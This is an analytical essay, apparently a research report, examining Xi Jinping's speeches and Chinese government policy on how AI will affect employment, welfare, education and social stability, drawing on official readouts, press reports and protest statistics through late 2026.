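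Under the fourth point, reform, the market keeps the decisive role in allocating labour, while the government improves job services, helps people start businesses and removes barriers to moving between places and employers. Under the fifth, workers' rights, Xi wants officials to tackle unpaid wages and illegal layoffs, and to extend trials of injury insurance for people in new forms of employment. These measures would help a delivery rider with a bad employer, but not a rider lawfully dismissed because her employer had switched to drones.

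### Work before welfare

In the same speech, Xi said that people should build better lives through diligence and must reject "the mentality of seeking benefits without contribution". Xinhua left this out of the readout as well, but Xi had made the argument at greater length in his 2021 common prosperity speech. He said then that the government can't take on everything and should concentrate on basic needs. He also said that China must avoid the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", even when it is richer and has more money to spend.

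At the economic conference that December, Xi used Latin America as his example. He said some countries in the region had turned to populism, supported "lazy people" with generous benefits until they could no longer afford to, and then stayed stuck at a middle level of income. He added that governments can't lower benefits once they have raised them.

Xi objects that the state can't afford generous welfare and that it encourages idleness. Both objections would be weaker if demand for labour fell permanently. If AI made the economy much more productive, the state could afford far more welfare, provided it managed to tax the owners of the machines. And benefits couldn't discourage people from working if there were no jobs for them. Xi rules out welfarism even for a richer China, so he seems to assume that idle people there could still find jobs.

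In the common prosperity speech, Xi wants higher basic pensions and subsistence payments, and a smaller gap in benefits between people with and without jobs. But a basic income high enough to replace wages would be hard to reconcile with what he says, because people of working age would receive it without contributing anything. In The Indian Express' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs, rejuvenate economy*, Alicia Garcia-Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, predicts that automation will lower wages and raise youth unemployment, and says the population can't cope with the shock without some kind of universal basic income.

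A large expansion of subsidised public jobs would fit Xi's principles better, because people would contribute something for their income, even if a machine could do the work more cheaply. It would also let the government support many displaced workers without reversing its position on welfare. However, Xi has not proposed this as a response to AI, and the posts he mentions are for a limited group of people.

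Some Chinese scholars think the premise is wrong. Feng Menglong, writing about the idea of a "welfare disease", argues that high benefits don't necessarily make people lazy or dependent and that welfare states can be innovative and competitive. Feng thinks the idea is most harmful in countries with immature welfare systems, because it slows the building of those systems. Feng wants China's system to be fairer and more generous.

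### How far retraining can go

Xi's diagnosis works well when technology displaces only some workers. Suppose software replaces half the bookkeepers in a city where care homes are short of staff. The city can train some of the bookkeepers as carers and help them move, and the care homes can raise pay until enough of them take the jobs. Unemployment rises for a while and then falls.

Population trends make this easier. If the workforce shrinks by 1 per cent a year, employers can manage with 1 per cent fewer workers each year without raising the unemployment rate, as long as people can move between jobs. About 300 million Chinese people are due to retire in the next decade, according to the Indian Express. A leader facing that prospect would welcome some automation.

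But retirement doesn't necessarily open the right jobs for the 12.7 million people due to graduate from Chinese universities in 2026. The Straits Times reports that Peking University researchers examined more than a million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024 and found that recruitment fell more in occupations with greater exposure to large language models, such as accounting, editing, sales and programming. Many graduates want these jobs. The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall, since other things also hurt these occupations in the same years. If AI did cause it, an official using Xi's framework would conclude that China is training too many accountants and should train more people for other work.

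That advice is sound only while the work people retrain for still needs them. If robots and software also took over much of the caring, driving and warehouse work, the retrained bookkeepers would compete with everyone else for a shrinking number of jobs, and wages would fall even for those who found one. More training would then leave people better qualified but still unemployed. Vacancies would also become a less useful guide, because a factory that can't find workers may buy robots, which ends the shortage without giving anyone a job.

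A permanent decline in the demand for labour could look much like mismatch in its early years, with some trades cutting staff while others are hiring. An official could tell the two apart by comparing total vacancies with the number of jobseekers and by checking whether people who retrain keep their new jobs and earn a decent wage. Xi asks for impact assessments and research into the causes of labour shortages, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade him that mismatch was no longer the main problem.

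### Could he change his mind?

Xi may have been describing only the economy of 2024. In the Chinese text of the employment speech, he calls mismatch the main contradiction in employment "at present" (*dangqian*), a qualification the official English version omits. "Main contradiction" is a Party term for the most important problem at a given stage. In the common prosperity speech, Xi refers to a change in the main contradiction facing Chinese society. He could therefore announce a new main problem in employment without admitting that the old diagnosis was wrong.

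Other Chinese leaders may already be more worried than Xi. Semafor's *China tries to balances AI push with job displacement fears* cites a Wall Street Journal report that one of China's vice premiers was "shaken" in 2025 when the country's largest employers warned of AI's potential effect on their workforces. Geopolitechs lists an article in Study Times, the Central Party School's newspaper, among those that treat serious job losses as likely and call for early action. Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026) reports that the State Council's guidelines of October 2026 include monitoring and early warning of employment risks from AI. Shujing He of the consultancy Plenum told Reuters that the government's emphasis on new jobs leaves it room to respond if AI proves more disruptive.

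Xi has not publicly revised the diagnosis, and officials still use it. In its June 2026 plan, the State Council named a widening mismatch between workers' skills and employers' needs as the main problem in the job market, according to Caixin Global (2026). That month, a university campus in Nanning put the 2024 speech first in a study pack for its Party committee. When Xi discussed AI and inequality in Shanghai in July, in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (2026), he focused mostly on poorer countries falling behind richer ones. He warned against "creating new historical injustice in AI" but didn't mention how income is divided between workers and the owners of machines.

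Xi's position on welfare would be harder to change than his diagnosis of unemployment. He described mismatch as the main problem at present, but he rejected welfarism even for a richer future China.

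## What place do workers and schools have in "new quality productive forces"?

Xi told the Politburo in May 2024 that new quality productive forces would create more good jobs. He had defined the term for the same audience four months earlier. He mentioned workers but not AI in that definition, which is the closest he has come to a general account of what new technology should do to labour.

### From Heilongjiang to the Politburo

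Xi introduced the term in September 2023 on a tour of the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. He asked officials to use scientific resources to develop emerging and future industries and so form "new productive forces", according to Xinhua's *Xi urges Heilongjiang to firmly grasp strategic position in China's overall development* (2023). The article mentions snow tourism and digital and biological technology for farms, but not AI. At a symposium in Harbin during the tour, Xi listed new energy, new materials, advanced manufacturing and electronic information as industries to cultivate, according to SMM (2023), a metals-market news service.

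English translations of "new quality productive forces" vary, partly because the Chinese word *shengchanli* means both "productive forces" and "productivity". Trivium China's *The forces awaken* (September 2023) interpreted the phrase as a call to commercialise technology and help small innovative companies grow until they could contribute steadily to growth, employment and innovation.

Xi raised the idea of "new quality productive forces" on visits to four provinces and regions from July 2023, and in December he told the Central Economic Work Conference that disruptive technologies should create new industries. The national legislature made the idea a top economic priority in March 2024, according to Kwan's *China's Vision for Promoting "New Quality Productive Forces"*.

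Between those two meetings, on 31 January 2024, Xi defined the term at a Politburo study session on high-quality development. The members studied without an outside lecturer this time, and several spoke about their own areas of work, according to the readout in CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Accelerating the Development of New Qualitative Productive Forces*. In an unusually personal passage of the full speech, *Advancing New Quality Productive Forces Is Essential and a Key Priority* (Xi, 2024), he explains why he proposed the concept and says he has "given a lot of thought" to what it means. Drafters may have worked on the wording, but Xi claims the idea as his own, so the definition is better evidence of his views than most Party formulas.

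### What the definition contains

Innovation plays the leading role in Xi's definition. It covers management and institutions as well as technology, so a hospital that reorganised its wards to treat more patients with the same staff would count. He expects the new forces to come from technological breakthroughs, better allocation of resources such as capital and data, and industrial upgrading. They should replace the older model of growth, which he elsewhere in the speech calls inefficient expansion with poor returns.

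The readout describes a large rise in total factor productivity (TFP) as the "core sign" of the new forces. This directs officials toward efficiency rather than more factories, but Xi sets no figure for "large". Like productivity per worker, TFP can rise whether software helps an insurer's claims staff or replaces them, so it can't show whether he expects people to keep their jobs.

The definition also calls for a "leap" in labourers, means of labour, subjects of labour and the way they are combined. The official English version of the speech uses the weaker "upgrade", and Beijing Foreign Affairs Office's *New quality productive forces* (2024) uses "qualitative changes". The word in the Chinese readout, *yuesheng*, means a leap, so Xi was asking for more than a small amount of extra training.

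The three categories come from Marx. *Developing new, high-quality productive forces* (Lan, 2023), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, explains that in Marxist theory a productive force is the combined power of labour and the means of production. Marx divided the means of production into means of labour, which are the things people work with, such as tools and machines, and subjects of labour, which are the things they work on, such as soil, ore or cloth. In a container port, the crane driver is the labourer, the crane is a means of labour and the containers are the subject of labour. Software that steers the crane would also be a means of labour, however intelligent it was.

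### An upgraded worker or no worker

Upgrading the crane driver could mean training her to supervise automatic cranes from a control room, while removing her would mean running the port without her. The difference is clear for one worker but much harder to see across a whole port. Suppose one supervisor can look after six automatic cranes, each of which used to need a driver. If the port's traffic grows sixfold and it buys cranes to match, all six drivers can become supervisors. If traffic stays the same, one driver gets a better job and the other five have to leave. The workforce ends up more skilled in both cases, and both fit Xi's definition because he describes the quality of the workers but not their number.

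The English edition of Qiushi illustrates the speech with a photograph of Xi watching a fully automated container terminal at Rizhao, in Shandong province. The editors evidently saw no conflict between automated docks and a programme for better workers, but they presumably chose the picture themselves, so it isn't evidence of Xi's views.

An economy with hardly any workers would be harder to fit into the definition, which includes a leap in the quality of labourers. Marx also held that only human labour creates new value. However, he wrote at length about machines putting people out of work, so Xi could have discussed displacement in Marxist terms, but he chose to discuss improving the quality of labourers.

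I put little weight on this choice, because the leader of a communist party is likely to keep the labourer in a Marxist definition whatever he expects machines to do. In his April 2025 speech for the trade unions' centenary, three days after the Politburo's session on AI, Xi urged the working class to make new and greater contributions to modernisation. He has political reasons to talk like this even if he privately expects there to be less work.

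Xi's remarks on ownership and income are more informative. In the January 2024 speech, he calls productive forces the final cause of all social and political change and says the "relations of production", meaning roughly who owns and directs production and how people share the output, must keep up with them. He uses this doctrine to argue for deeper market reform, fewer barriers to the movement of resources, and better ways of rewarding labour, knowledge, technology, management, capital and data. Someone who expected machines to replace most labour could instead use it to argue for a new system of ownership or a new way of distributing income.

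If machines did most of the work, paying each factor of production according to its contribution would send most income to the owners of capital and data. Xi doesn't raise this problem. He wants pay to reflect the market value of knowledge and talent, which makes sense only if both remain scarce. This suggests that in early 2024 he expected human skill to keep its market value.

### How AI joined the programme

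Xi and other officials gradually attached AI to the term "new quality productive forces". In June 2024 Xi mentioned both in his letter to the Tianjin expo. At the April 2025 study session he said AI should upgrade traditional industries and open a faster route to new ones (CSET translation). He had said the same of innovation in general in January 2024.

The readout of the December 2025 Central Economic Work Conference put AI and new quality productive forces under the same heading. Xi's own speech there, part of which Qiushi later printed, grouped them the same way. He asked officials to keep generating new quality productive forces through technological innovation and, as part of the same task, to extend AI Plus and improve the governance of AI.

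Others have linked AI to new quality productive forces more directly. In January 2026 the state broadcaster's video service presented Xi's instructions on AI as part of the main directions for developing these forces (CCTV+'s *Xi Outlines Main Directions for Developing New Quality Productive Forces* (2026)). A month later Premier Li Qiang called for a push in AI innovation and application to foster them, according to Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026). Xi still sometimes discusses the two separately. In his speech to senior officials on 20 January 2026, he mentioned AI in a passage on changing circumstances and the new forces in a later passage on industry.

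AI was thus added to an existing programme, and none of these texts changes the definition. If Xi had decided that AI was something other than a better tool, revising the definition would have been an efficient way to tell officials. That he didn't is weak evidence that he still thinks of AI as a means of labour, since he may also have wanted to avoid changing a definition that the whole Party had just learned.

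### Old industries and duplicated projects

Xi began setting limits on the campaign for "new quality productive forces" five weeks after defining the term. On 5 March 2024 he told legislators from Jiangsu, a rich manufacturing province, that developing these forces did not mean neglecting or abandoning traditional industries. He warned against a "mad scramble" and bubbles, and wanted each place to choose industries that suited its resources, existing firms and research, according to Xinhua's *Xi highlights developing new quality productive forces according to local conditions* (2024). He also wanted older industries to adopt new technology and become smarter and greener.

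Xi summed up the order of events as "building the new before discarding the old", which implies that some old industry will go. If officials followed this in a textile town, a new employer would arrive before the mill closed, and the millworkers would have somewhere to apply for work. Xi thus seems to expect a change large enough to need managing but slow enough for the state to manage, which is close to the idea of an absorbable shock.

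But the state can make sure new industries are built before old ones close only where it controls the investment. A city government that finances an industrial park can delay closing the old one. It has much less influence over a company that buys a translation program and stops hiring translators. Xi was talking about industries, and his rule would do little for office workers whose tasks disappear while their firm stays open.

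Xi gave his bluntest warning at a conference on cities in July 2025, when he complained that local governments always proposed the same few projects: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The *People's Daily* put the remarks on its front page. They were unusually colloquial for state media, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Xi questions local officials on EV, AI plans in rare rebuke* (2025).

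The background was overcapacity and falling prices. The same report says that electric-car makers were using less than half their capacity. Twenty-six provinces' targets for new energy storage added up to more than double the national target. Nominal economic growth, which includes price changes, had slowed to 3.9 per cent in the second quarter, the lowest rate outside the pandemic since the quarterly figures began in 1993.

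Xi's question is mostly about local government, though it could look like doubt about AI. If thirty provinces each build a computing centre and leave it half idle, they waste money however powerful AI turns out to be. A leader who expected AI to transform the economy might well want a few large centres instead, and in April 2025 Xi had asked for overall planning of computing infrastructure. His list is more revealing, because it puts AI beside electric cars as a sector in which China can build too much. Someone who thought AI would soon do most of the country's work would probably worry more about having too little computing power.

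Xi or his editors softened the remark in print. The version of the speech that Qiushi (2026) published the following January leaves out the question and only asks cities to play to their own strengths and avoid "homogeneous competition".

### Six future industries

At the Politburo's January 2026 study session, Xi named six fields as the main targets for 2026 to 2030: quantum technology, biomanufacturing, hydrogen and fusion energy, brain-computer interfaces, embodied AI and sixth-generation mobile networks. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026).

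The list spans six diverse fields. A government that expected AI to overtake every other source of growth during the plan would have less reason to support such a range. But the list includes only future industries, and AI software, which Xi had promoted for years, was probably too well established by 2026 to count as one.

In *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi (2026) told officials to match the pace of development to national needs, the maturity of each technology and the resources available, starting with what is easier and closer. He warned them against following fashion and "burning money". The readouts omit the remark about burning money, which became public only when Qiushi printed the full speech in June. Xi also argued that new industries last longer when they grow from a solid base of traditional ones.

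Humanoid robots show why he was worried. China had more than 140 makers in 2025, which released over 330 products, according to industry ministry figures that the journalists Wang and Zhang (2026) cite. One company's founder told them that unevenly applied glue in the motors had made some of its robots move abnormally. Many of these firms are likely to fail even if the technology succeeds, as car makers and internet companies did in earlier booms. Local officials who had subsidised them would be left with the debts.

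Xi still wanted "extraordinary measures" to obtain the core technologies that China lacks. He told officials to raise long-term capital because these industries take years to develop and carry high market risks. He ended by warning that leaders who don't follow science would be like the blind men in the fable, each feeling a different part of the elephant. He apparently expects large changes over a long period, with no sudden break before 2030. That would be compatible with science transforming the economy in the longer run, since fusion power or cheap biomanufacturing could do so without putting most people out of work.

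With all these warnings, Xi was trying to stop local officials from wasting money, and he would have had reason to do so whatever he thought AI would eventually achieve. They are therefore better evidence of the speed he wants than of the final scale he expects.

### From AI specialists to every pupil

Xi's remarks on education show more clearly what kind of worker he thinks China will need. In a May 2019 letter to an international conference on AI and education in Beijing, he said education had an important mission to train high-level AI personnel who were creative and could work in teams, according to Xinhua's *Xi sends congratulatory letter to int'l conference on AI, education* (2019). The letter also contains his stock phrase about people and machines working together, as China Daily's *Technologies expected to help bolster education* reported.

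Sun Chunlan, then a vice-premier, read Xi's letter to the conference and said that it explained AI's "revolutionary influence" on education (China's State Council's *Vice-premier attends conference on AI, education* (2019)). Xi's own wording in the reported passages is milder. He says that AI has a profound effect on how people produce, live and learn, and that China takes its impact on education seriously.

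A letter about high-level personnel shows only that Xi wanted more specialists. They would be useful whatever effect he expected AI to have, even if he thought their work would eventually make other people's jobs unnecessary.

In January 2024 Xi asked for a wider range of skills. He wanted universities to change their subjects and teaching to supply the people urgently needed for the new productive forces. He listed leading scientists, engineers and "master craftsmen", and called for more skills training for workers. The list and the call for training appear in the Qiushi text but not in the readout, which concentrates on universities and qualified specialists. Officials who read only the readout would have learned much less about ordinary workers' place in the programme.

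The master craftsmen matter because they work with their hands. If Xi had thought that robots would soon match skilled machinists and fitters, he would have had little reason to mention these workers alongside scientists. He did so before the recent boom in humanoid robots, but in May 2024 he again called for vocational education and lifelong training as part of his answer to the mismatch between workers and jobs.

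Xi went furthest at the April 2025 session, where he called for AI education at every stage of schooling and AI literacy for all of society. He also asked for better ways to evaluate AI researchers and support their careers. In six years his focus had widened from training specialists to teaching everyone, which suggests he now expects AI to reach almost every occupation.

### How much AI lessons prove

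Xi's wish for everyone to learn to use AI is some evidence that he expects people to go on working with it. Teaching takes years and costs money, and pupils would gain little economically from learning to operate machines that will soon need no operator.

But Xi has other reasons to promote education. The tour where he introduced "new quality productive forces" included a visit to Harbin Engineering University, which grew out of a military engineering institute. There he linked the university's work to building a strong country and a strong military (Xinhua). In the December 2025 speech, he listed a plan for education, science and talent under innovation, alongside AI Plus. Schools and universities are part of China's competition with other countries, and he would want good engineers even if he expected most other workers to become unnecessary. People also need to understand AI to avoid being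 cheated by it, or to deal with government offices that use it.

The call for AI education is probably weak evidence of which economic impact Xi expects, because it is hard to think of a major government that would refuse to teach children about AI. Suppose, with invented figures, that a leader who saw AI as a productivity tool would be certain to make the call, and that one who expected AI to replace most labour would make it four times out of five. An observer who had thought the two views equally likely should then put the odds at only 5 to 4 in favour of the productivity tool view.

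The purpose Xi gives for education is somewhat better evidence of the economic impact he expects than the fact that he promotes it. He wants university subjects to follow the needs of industry more closely, which would be odd if he thought industry would need few graduates by the time today's pupils left university. Someone who expected paid work to become scarce might instead justify schooling by its benefits to citizenship, culture or a good life outside work.

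Xi could still reverse course fairly easily. A ministry can rewrite a syllabus in a year or two, and a university can close a course to new students and let current ones finish. A pupil who has spent ten years preparing for a job that no longer exists can't get that time back, but the government has promised her only lessons, not a job or an income.

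## Does Xi see AI as a threat to social stability or a means of keeping it?

Xi mostly presents AI as a means of keeping order. He also warns that it could escape control, breach ethical rules or make the internet harder to police. But in his main published remarks on AI and public order, he never says that it could cause unrest by putting people out of work. He has said that technology affects employment and that employment affects stability, but journalists and analysts are usually the ones who connect these two claims.

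### Governing with AI

Chinese officials use the term "social governance" for managing society, from public services to policing and the prevention of unrest. At the October 2018 study session on AI, Xi wanted AI used across that range. In DigiChina's translation, he asked for AI systems for government services and decision-making, "accurate prediction of public requirements", smart cities and the "deep application" of AI in public security. These requests come in a passage on people's livelihoods, directly after medicine, elder care and domestic service.

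Predicting what the public needs could mean better services or closer surveillance. If a city's software showed a rise in complaints about cold radiators in one district, officials could send engineers or police before residents gathered outside the government offices. Xi doesn't distinguish between these uses, and both would help keep the district quiet.

The State Council had been more explicit in the national AI plan it issued in July 2017. In DigiChina's translation, *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’ (2017)* (2017), the council said AI would play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability. It expected AI to forecast major developments in infrastructure and public safety, and to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner".

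In the next paragraph, the council warns that AI may transform employment structures and have far-reaching effects on social stability. So the government had expressed both ideas fifteen months before Xi's 2018 session. But the council lists employment alongside legal problems, privacy violations and international relations, and doesn't say which would disturb stability. At that session, Xi repeated the plan's hopes for governance in milder terms, and the readout does not include the plan's warning about employment.

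Xi presented AI as a hazard when he led a Politburo session on public order in February 2025. He listed AI security among the tasks of public safety, along with disaster relief, workplace safety, food and drugs, and cybersecurity, according to CSIS's *Xi Jinping Emphasizes Unwavering Implementation of the Holistic Approach to National Security*. The other items suggest that he had accidents and misuse in mind. He also told officials to use modern technology to govern society more effectively and to prevent trouble rather than react to it. The readout mentions common prosperity and people's well-being as part of a peaceful country, but not employment.

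The Politburo held a study session on governing the internet in November 2025. Xi said there that AI and big data bring "new challenges" for this work but also provide "supporting conditions", according to CSET's translation of the Chinese readout, Xinhua's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). The official English version, Xinhua's *Xi stresses improving long-term mechanisms for cyberspace governance* (2025), makes the same point in slightly different words. Xi doesn't name the challenges in either version, but he was probably thinking of false or hostile content, which AI makes cheap to produce.

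Xi also wanted officials to get better at using the internet to learn what people want, though this request is only in the Chinese version. In a note on the translation, CSET judges that he sees AI more as a help than a threat to the Party's control of the internet. That seems right, since he follows the remark about challenges by encouraging new technology. But CSET's judgement is only about online control, and the readout contains nothing about jobs.

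Xi had political reasons to care about the internet, whatever he thought about automation. Wang Hsin-hsien, a political scientist at Taiwan's National Chengchi University, argues in *中共第23次集體學習「加強網絡生態治理」之分析* (2025) that the leadership now treats internet security as a matter of regime security. Wang notes that China has 1.123 billion internet users, nearly 80 per cent of its population.

Xi wants existing ministries, police forces and city governments to use AI to do their present work better. This is more modest than transforming society, which AI surveillance could in principle do by itself. Karnofsky's definition of transformative AI includes that route.

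### From lost jobs to unrest

Automation would endanger order only if AI removed jobs faster than the economy created suitable new ones and left many people without decent work or income. Enough of them would also have to act on their anger in ways the authorities couldn't easily contain. Xi has discussed parts of this sequence, but not all of it.

The most likely place for Xi to call AI a threat to social stability is a speech he gave to provincial and ministerial leaders in January 2019, less than three months after the first AI session. He covered the major risks facing China in politics, ideology, the economy, science and technology, society, the external environment and the Party itself. Under science and technology, he asked for an early-warning system and faster legislation on AI, gene editing, medical diagnostics, autonomous driving, drones and service robots, according to Xinhua's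 *Improve Prevention and Control Capabilities, Focus on Preventing and Resolving Major Risks*. Several of these technologies could replace drivers, couriers or waiters, but the readout presents them as a matter of technological security.

Xi also discussed employment elsewhere in the 2019 speech. In the passage on the economy, he told officials to help firms keep their staff. In the passage on social stability, he put employment first among the practical problems they had to solve, ahead of education and social security. He also mentioned the difficulty of resettling workers from "zombie enterprises", failing firms that survive on outside support. So he was willing to discuss job losses with officials as a risk to be managed, at least when weak companies were closing. He told them to stop one kind of risk from setting off another, but he didn't use AI and unemployment as an example.

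Two later speeches come closer to a warning about AI and unrest. In his 2021 speech on common prosperity, Xi mentioned both the surge of populism abroad and technology's harm to jobs and incomes, but he didn't say that one had caused the other. In his May 2024 speech on employment, he said that employment bears on the country's long-term stability and that digital transformation was worsening the mismatch between workers and jobs. This amounts to a warning about AI and unrest only if the reader takes "digital transformation" to mean AI, "mismatch" to mean a loss of jobs, and a general remark about stability to be a forecast of disorder.

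| Text | Does technology affect jobs? | Do jobs affect stability? | Does technology help keep order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Council AI plan, July 2017 | Yes, AI | Implied, in the same list of risks | Yes, AI |
| Xi, AI session, October 2018 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, AI |
| Xi, APEC, November 2018 | Yes, new technology | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Xi, major risks, January 2019 | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes, digital policing |
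| Xi, common prosperity, August 2021 | Yes, new technology | Implied, through inequality | Not mentioned |
| Xi, employment, May 2024 | Yes, digital transformation | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Xi, public order, February 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, "modern technology" |
| Xi, internet, November 2025 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, AI |

Journalists often make the connection between AI, jobs and social unrest themselves. A February 2026 Bloomberg report in The Straits Times described Xi as facing a dilemma, because he needs AI to compete with the United States but the Party has to create enough jobs to prevent social unrest. The Straits Times' *As employment pressures grow, China turns to AI to create new jobs* (2026) likewise calls employment politically sensitive because of its potential link to unrest. This is a reasonable reading of the Party's interests, but neither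 report quotes Xi making the connection.

Other officials have been more direct about jobs. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry, said in January 2026 that employment pressures from AI were "inevitable", according to the Bloomberg report. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* reports that the State Council urged local governments in October to be careful about how fast labour-intensive industries adopt AI. The labour minister, Wang Xiaoping, acknowledged in March that AI was profoundly affecting employment, but said she was confident of keeping it stable.

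Xi sometimes uses the word "stability" in speeches that mention AI. In November 2026, he told business leaders that there could be "no security without stability" (Xi, 2026, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit*). He was talking about peace in the Asia-Pacific, so the remark has no bearing on how Chinese workers might respond to automation.

### Young people without work

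Unemployment in China is highest among the young. In October 2026 the urban rate was 17.2 per cent for people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, and 7.3 per cent for those aged 25 to 29, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *兩連降！大陸10月青年失業率降至17.2%* (2026). For people aged 30 to 59 it was 3.9 per cent. The overall rate was 5.1 per cent, below the government's target of about 5.5 per cent, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026).

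Youth unemployment usually rises in summer, when graduates start looking for work, and the 12.7 million graduates of 2026 are the largest group on record. *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026), published in the business magazine Caixin, reports that the youth rate reached 18.9 per cent in August 2026. That equalled the previous high under the current method, set in August 2025 (Milliyet, *Çin'de genç işsizlik oranı eylülde azaldı*, 2026). The statistics bureau has left students out of the figures since December 2023. It had suspended publication that August, after the old method produced a record 21.3 per cent for June.

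These figures would fit with AI leading employers to hire fewer beginners while keeping experienced staff, but a weak economy with a record number of graduates would produce much the same pattern. The youth unemployment rate for September 2026 was 18 per cent, only 0.3 points higher than a year earlier, and the rate for people aged 30 to 59 hadn't changed, according to 聯合新聞網's *中國9月青年失業率回落至18% 仍較去年同期高* (2026). Yet AI advanced quickly in that year. The official statistics therefore give Xi good reason to worry about young people, but little evidence that AI is already putting large numbers of people out of work.

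### What workers protest about

The Chinese media can't report freely on protests, so outsiders have to piece together a count. The *China Dissent Monitor* (2026), a database run by the American pro-democracy organisation Freedom House, draws on news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media, and concentrates on group action in public places. It recorded 5,343 protests in 2025, up 44 per cent from 3,704 in 2024.

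The table gives Freedom House's figures for three recent quarters, the last two as reported in 聯合新聞網's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026).

| Quarter | Protests recorded | Led by workers | Led by homeowners or other property owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2025 | 1,363 | 54% | 22% |
| April to June 2026 | 846 | 24% | 36% |
| July to September 2026 | 948 | 44% | 27% |

The workers' share rises before the Lunar New Year holiday, when builders and others demand their unpaid wages. Building sites accounted for 52.8 per cent of worker protests in the third quarter of 2026, far above construction's share of non-farm jobs, according to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. That October, nine builders in the southern city of Shantou climbed onto the roof of an apartment block to demand the wages they were owed.

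The third-quarter total was a third lower than a year earlier, while workers' share of offline protests rose from 38.2 to 45.2 per cent. These figures imply that recorded worker protests fell by about a fifth. Freedom House links the overall decline to tighter censorship and doubts that it reflects a real fall in protests. It estimates that China has about 100,000 collective protests a year, which would mean it recorded only about one in twenty in 2025. The totals are therefore a poor guide to whether unrest is rising.

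They are an even poorer guide to automation. An unpaid builder wants money that an employer already owes, so a local government can end the protest by making somebody pay. A taxi driver who loses passengers to driverless cars has no unpaid wages to claim. Baidu's robotaxis worried taxi drivers in Wuhan in 2024, and the company has since expanded the service to at least 22 cities, according to The Straits Times. The published protest figures don't count workers displaced by technology separately, so they can't show whether such worries have led to more protests.

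Unemployed graduates may be less likely than builders to protest together, because they don't share a workplace and no single employer has wronged them. Many could be unhappy for years without appearing in a count of public protests, though the Party might still see their complaints online.

### An older programme

Xi's use of AI in policing and administration is weak evidence that he expects unrest from automation, because he has many other reasons to want it. Freedom House (2026) has recorded 3,312 protests since 2023 by homeowners, many of whom belong to the middle class that grew with the property market. Newtalk reports over 1,100 protests about land seizures and forced relocation since June 2022. A government facing these disputes would want better information and faster police work even if AI replaced no workers.

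The programme also predates generative AI. In his January 2019 speech on risks, almost four years before ChatGPT came out, Xi called for an "informatized" system of public security, built on digital information. At a conference on the courts and police earlier that month, he asked for faster modernisation of social governance, according to CSIS. In both the 2019 speech and the February 2025 session, he also promoted the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era practice of mobilising local people to settle disputes and enforce good conduct. In his recent remarks, he mostly adds AI to methods he already favoured.

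The early dates don't rule out a worry about jobs, since the State Council had foreseen changes in employment by 2017. But if that worry had motivated the programme, Xi would probably have given it more attention as AI improved. He might have named drivers or graduates as groups to watch, or told police and labour officials to share information about firms replacing staff with AI. The readouts of the two 2025 sessions contain nothing like this, although they may omit things he said.

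Confidence in AI as a tool of government could make Xi less cautious about automation. If he believes that officials can detect discontent early and settle it locally, he may accept more job losses than he otherwise would. His speeches would then sound much like those of a leader who expected few job losses, because either leader would praise AI and say little about unemployment. But good information would solve only part of the problem, since a city government that knew which taxi drivers were angry would still have to find them work or pay them.

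## What has China's government done about AI and jobs?

China's government has gone further than Xi in connecting AI with lost jobs. In September 2024 the subject took up one clause in a general document on employment, and by October 2026 it had its own list of 18 tasks. Nearly all the new duties fall on officials, while employers have mostly received encouragement.

### From one clause to a plan

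The Party's Central Committee and the State Council first acted on AI and jobs in September 2024, four months after Xi's Politburo speech on employment. In joint guidelines on full employment, they told officials to respond to the effect of AI and other fast-developing technologies on jobs and, as Xi had asked in May, to check major policies and projects for the risk of unemployment. The sentence on AI includes no specific measure or deadline.

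The State Council (2025) was a little more specific when it launched AI Plus the following August. In the employment clause, quoted in *中国加强AI就业替代风险预警* by the Singapore newspaper 联合早报, the council asks ministries and provinces to use AI to create new jobs and improve existing ones. It also asks them to assess the employment risks of AI applications and steer resources for innovation towards uses that could create many jobs. The council didn't say who should assess the risks or which applications needed assessment, so an official under pressure to raise adoption could write a short assessment and proceed.

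In October 2025 the Central Committee adopted its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which a group led by Xi had drafted. The committee asked for better assessment and early warning of effects on employment, and for a response to the combined pressure of new technology and changes abroad. This passage refers to new technology in general, not AI specifically.

The national legislature approved the full outline of the plan in March 2026. The outline, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026－2030年）规划纲要*, has a chapter each on employment, income distribution and social security in the part on common prosperity. Social governance comes two parts later, under national security. The planners treated jobs and public order separately, much as Xi does in his speeches.

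By then the labour ministry had promised a separate document on AI and jobs. It announced this at a January press briefing, along with plans to support important industries and groups such as graduates, according to the People's Government of Hunan Province's *China to Unveil Policy to Address AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). The news site Huanqiu reports from the same briefing that the government subsidised more than 11 million training places in 2025. The ministry planned five training programmes for 2026, including one in AI skills and one to prepare rural migrants for jobs in health and elder care.

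Ministry officials usually answer worries about AI with job creation figures. They counted 12.67 million new urban jobs in 2025, and the government reported 10.52 million for the first nine months of 2026, according to 联合早报. Like the total Xi gave in 2024, these figures don't count jobs lost, so they could stay high for some time even if AI were displacing many workers.

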